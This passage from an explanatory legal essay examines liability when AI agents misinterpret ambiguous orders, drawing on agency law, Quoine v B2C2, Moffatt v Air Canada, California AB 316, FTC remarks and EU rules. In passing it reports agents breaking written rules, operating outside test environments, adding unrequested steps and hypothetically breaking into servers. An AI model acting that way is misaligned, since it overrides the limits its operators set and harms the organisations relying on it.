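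Published terms therefore leave most of the loss with the deploying organisation. A company that wants to split the loss differently has to negotiate that before anything goes wrong, and small companies have little bargaining power.

### How the law treats an unclear order to a person

Agency law had rules for ambiguous instructions long before software could act on them. An agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Employees, brokers and solicitors are common examples. In the United States, the American Law Institute summarises these rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to.

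Section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, from 1958, covers ambiguous orders. If an order is ambiguous because of facts the agent has no notice of, the agent may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, even if that belief is wrong. If the agent should have noticed the ambiguity, the agent has authority to do only what the principal intended, except in an emergency.

Suppose the shop's manager had given the deletion job to a clerk. If every report the clerk had seen measured inactivity by logins, the clerk could reasonably do the same, and the shop couldn't complain that the clerk had exceeded the order. But if the clerk knew that the marketing department measured it by purchases, the clerk should have noticed that the order was ambiguous. The safe course was then to ask, because a clerk who guessed wrongly would have acted without authority.

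Under section 44, an agent who notices an ambiguity and guesses bears the risk of being wrong, even when the stakes are low. The earlier formula for deciding when to ask instead weighs the harm from a wrong guess against the trouble of asking.

The Restatement (Third), from 2006, replaced this with a more general test. Under section 2.02, agents have authority to do what they reasonably understand the principal to want when they act. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the official comment, which requires an agent to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". A human agent therefore can't rely on wording alone. A clerk would have a poor defence if they knew about the lawsuit but erased the evidence because the customer was technically inactive. Kolt adds that an agent may have a duty to seek clarification, although questions also take up the principal's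 time.

### Why software is not a legal agent

These rules don't apply to the shop's AI agent because the law doesn't recognise it as an agent. The Restatement (Third) requires both sides to be persons and the agent to consent. A person can be an individual, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Claude can't own money or owe damages, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

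A clerk who acts without authority might owe the shop compensation. If an AI agent does the same, the shop can claim only from a person or company, such as the vendor, whose terms may cap the claim. An investigator can still use the reasonableness test as a comparison, by asking whether a competent clerk with the same information would have read the order as the AI did, but a "no" doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

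Kolt also uses agency law as a source of ideas for designing and regulating AI agents. In one of his examples, an AI agent is told to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the products or the acceptable sales methods, so the agent would need discretion and guidance on how to use it. Human agents have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit. This means the principal doesn't have to forbid every possible abuse in advance. Kolt thinks that AI agents need something similar because the companies that build them have their own commercial interests.

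Other duties of human agents are harder to apply to AI agents. A human agent must tell the principal about facts the principal would want to know. If the shop's clerk had seen the customer's name on the list of legal holds, the clerk would have had to mention it. Kolt observes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI model "knows". Human agents also generally need the principal's consent before passing work to a subagent, except in emergencies, whereas an AI agent may be able to create its own subagents.

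Agency law also depends on rewards, penalties and monitoring, which work poorly on software. Programming a model to care about its own money would introduce the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty is meant to prevent. Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which better incentives wouldn't fix. People can't monitor an agent as fast as it acts, and a second AI agent monitoring the first could fail in the same ways.

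Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. If courts applied that rule directly to AI, an organisation could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agents less. Kolt proposes asking instead which of the companies involved could have prevented the harm, and which has the resources to compensate for it.

In the shop's case, these two questions may have different answers. The shop could have prevented the loss cheaply by keeping the agent away from live records, while the vendor has far more money. Kolt's criterion gives a court sensible factors to consider, but it doesn't settle how to weigh them.

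### When a program's knowledge is its programmer's

Courts have already had to decide what knowledge to attribute to a program. In April 2017, a technical fault left very few orders on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. The trading firm B2C2's program used a fallback price its programmer had set for such conditions, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

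In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which can make a contract void. But programs had made the trades on both sides, and no one at B2C2 had been watching. The court decided to assess the programmer's knowledge, because the programs were deterministic. They always produced the same output from the same input, so they did only what a person had set them up to do. The programmer had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and hadn't known that anyone would trade at it by mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

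The court could look to the programmer because he had chosen the price himself. In the shop's case, nobody made a comparable choice about what "inactive" meant. The manager typed the word, the vendor's engineers trained the model on a vast amount of text without thinking about this shop's customers, and the model defined the word by logins during the task. It might define it by purchases on another run, so it also isn't deterministic in the sense that mattered to the court. The trial judge had noted that the law might need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

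Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices. That approach might suit AI agents better, because it doesn't require a person to have written the interpretation the agent acted on. A court could ask how a reasonable person would have understood the manager's order. But it was a dissent, and the case concerned a mistake in a contract, not compensation for lost records.

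### Organisations are bound by what their software does

The outcome is easier to predict when software deals with an outsider. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's site, which the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't give such refunds after travel.

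Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal in British Columbia read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the customer had no reason to check one page against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

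The tribunal decided only that Air Canada, not its customer, should bear the loss. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts, and no chatbot supplier was a party to the case. To recover the money from a supplier, Air Canada would have needed a separate claim, probably under their contract.

Legislation on automated contracts reaches a similar result. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knows about it. The official comments describe the program as a tool and say its user is responsible for the results. The Act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct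 them and the individual acts promptly. This exception doesn't help a company whose own program has misread an instruction.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN trade law commission UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the shop's agent orders 10,000 boxes from a supplier that has always sold it 100 at a time. The supplier might not be able to enforce the order. If the supplier had no reason to be suspicious, the shop would have to pay for the boxes, and what it could recover from the vendor would depend on the vendor's terms. The rule applies only in countries that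 adopt it, and it concerns the shop and its supplier.

### California bars the excuse that the AI acted alone

California has barred the defence that Air Canada seemed to be making. Its Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

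Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, which clearly covers a coding agent. The statute applies to both the vendor and the deploying organisation, so neither Anthropic nor the shop could defend itself in California by arguing that Claude had acted alone.

Both would still have other defences. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The law doesn't make a defendant liable merely because its AI did harm, so Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A claimant would normally have to show something more, such as a failure to take ordinary care. State law already required that care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill.

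US courts sometimes judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. In the earlier example, keeping the backups out of the agent's reach reduced the expected loss from £200 to £21.80. If this would have cost £50, the shop would find it hard to justify leaving the backups exposed.

The difficult cases will be about foreseeability. A vendor can't argue that the model acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. When a system chooses its own steps, much the same evidence may support both arguments. Matthias's responsibility gap could therefore reappear in court as an argument that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument would be weaker for failures that the vendor's own guides warn about, such as a model adding steps nobody requested.

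Under comparative fault, a jury can divide fault between the companies, but the statute doesn't specify how to set the percentages. The shop could blame the vendor's model, the vendor could blame the permissions the shop set, and the jury might put 70% of the fault on one and 30% on the other. The statute also doesn't cancel a liability cap or indemnity in their contract, so the company that ends up paying may not be the one the jury considered most at fault.

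### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected talk of AI agents going rogue. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson considers such language an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He wanted to use existing consumer protection law before considering new laws.

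Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Ferguson's claim is a version of the view that agents execute instructions literally, and it doesn't fit every case. Brinsa points out that the agent at PocketOS broke its written rules, though it never exceeded the access it had been given. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, because a company that gives a tool access to live data can be responsible for the damage even if the tool didn't do what it was told.

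The remarks aren't law. Brinsa describes them as the chairman's "enforcement instinct", with no rule, statute or court decision behind them. Zweifel-Keegan takes the comment that "audit trails tell the real story" as a sign that companies will need logs of who authorised each task, what access they granted and what limits they enforced. Keeping such logs would be prudent anyway, but the FTC has not required it. At the end of September, news reports said that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly over agents that had operated outside their test environments.

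The remarks also leave open who "told" the tool, since the vendor, the deploying organisation and an employee may all have contributed to its instructions. Ferguson's earlier record suggests he is cautious about blaming vendors for what customers do. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company whose product could be misused isn't liable unless it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer intends to do something illegal with it. In December 2025 the agency set aside its order against Rytr.

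Criminal law may be harder to apply to an agent's actions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to a person who intentionally accesses a computer. If an employee asks an agent to fix a fault and it breaks into another company's server to do so, the employee may not have intended the break-in, and the agent isn't a person.

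### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

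The Directive also makes claims about complicated software easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Poor records could therefore weaken the manufacturer's defense.

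Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted somebody's family photographs, they might have a claim against the vendor. PocketOS couldn't claim under the Directive for its reservations database, and the shop couldn't claim for its customer records. The customer whose lawsuit suffered would probably have lost money in a way the Directive doesn't cover.

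A company that uses an agent to build software and then sells that software is itself a manufacturer. If a defect in the vendor's component made the finished product dangerous, the injured person could claim the full amount from either company, and neither could avoid the claim by relying on a contract term. The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law and their contract. For example, a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from a small software supplier.

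The Directive doesn't settle whether a reasonable misreading of an ambiguous order is a defect. A vendor could argue that people can't expect software to guess what an order leaves out. A claimant could reply that people are entitled to expect an agent to ask before it destroys something. As agents get better at asking for clarification, courts may come to expect it.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Liability for losses between businesses therefore still depends mainly on contracts and national law.

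### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but doesn't set compensation. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the vendor, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, watching for their own tendency to trust it too much, overriding its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

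This division of duties is clearer than anything in the vendors' terms. The vendor has to make oversight possible, and the deploying organisation has to provide someone able to carry it out. A company that assigned oversight to a junior employee with no power to stop the system would breach Article 26, even if that employee had agreed to take responsibility. Six months of logs wouldn't have been enough for the shop, because its lawyers asked for the missing record after eight months.

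Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Most coding agents would fall outside the duties even then. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act's classification that makes coding agents high-risk. The software an agent writes may still be high-risk. If a bank used Claude Code to build a system that scores loan applicants, that system would probably be high-risk, and the bank would have both the provider's and the deployer's duties.

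Responsibility can also shift after a sale. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider. The original vendor must then supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the vendor's terms include that restriction and a company uses the agent to rank job applicants anyway, the company would have to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's help.
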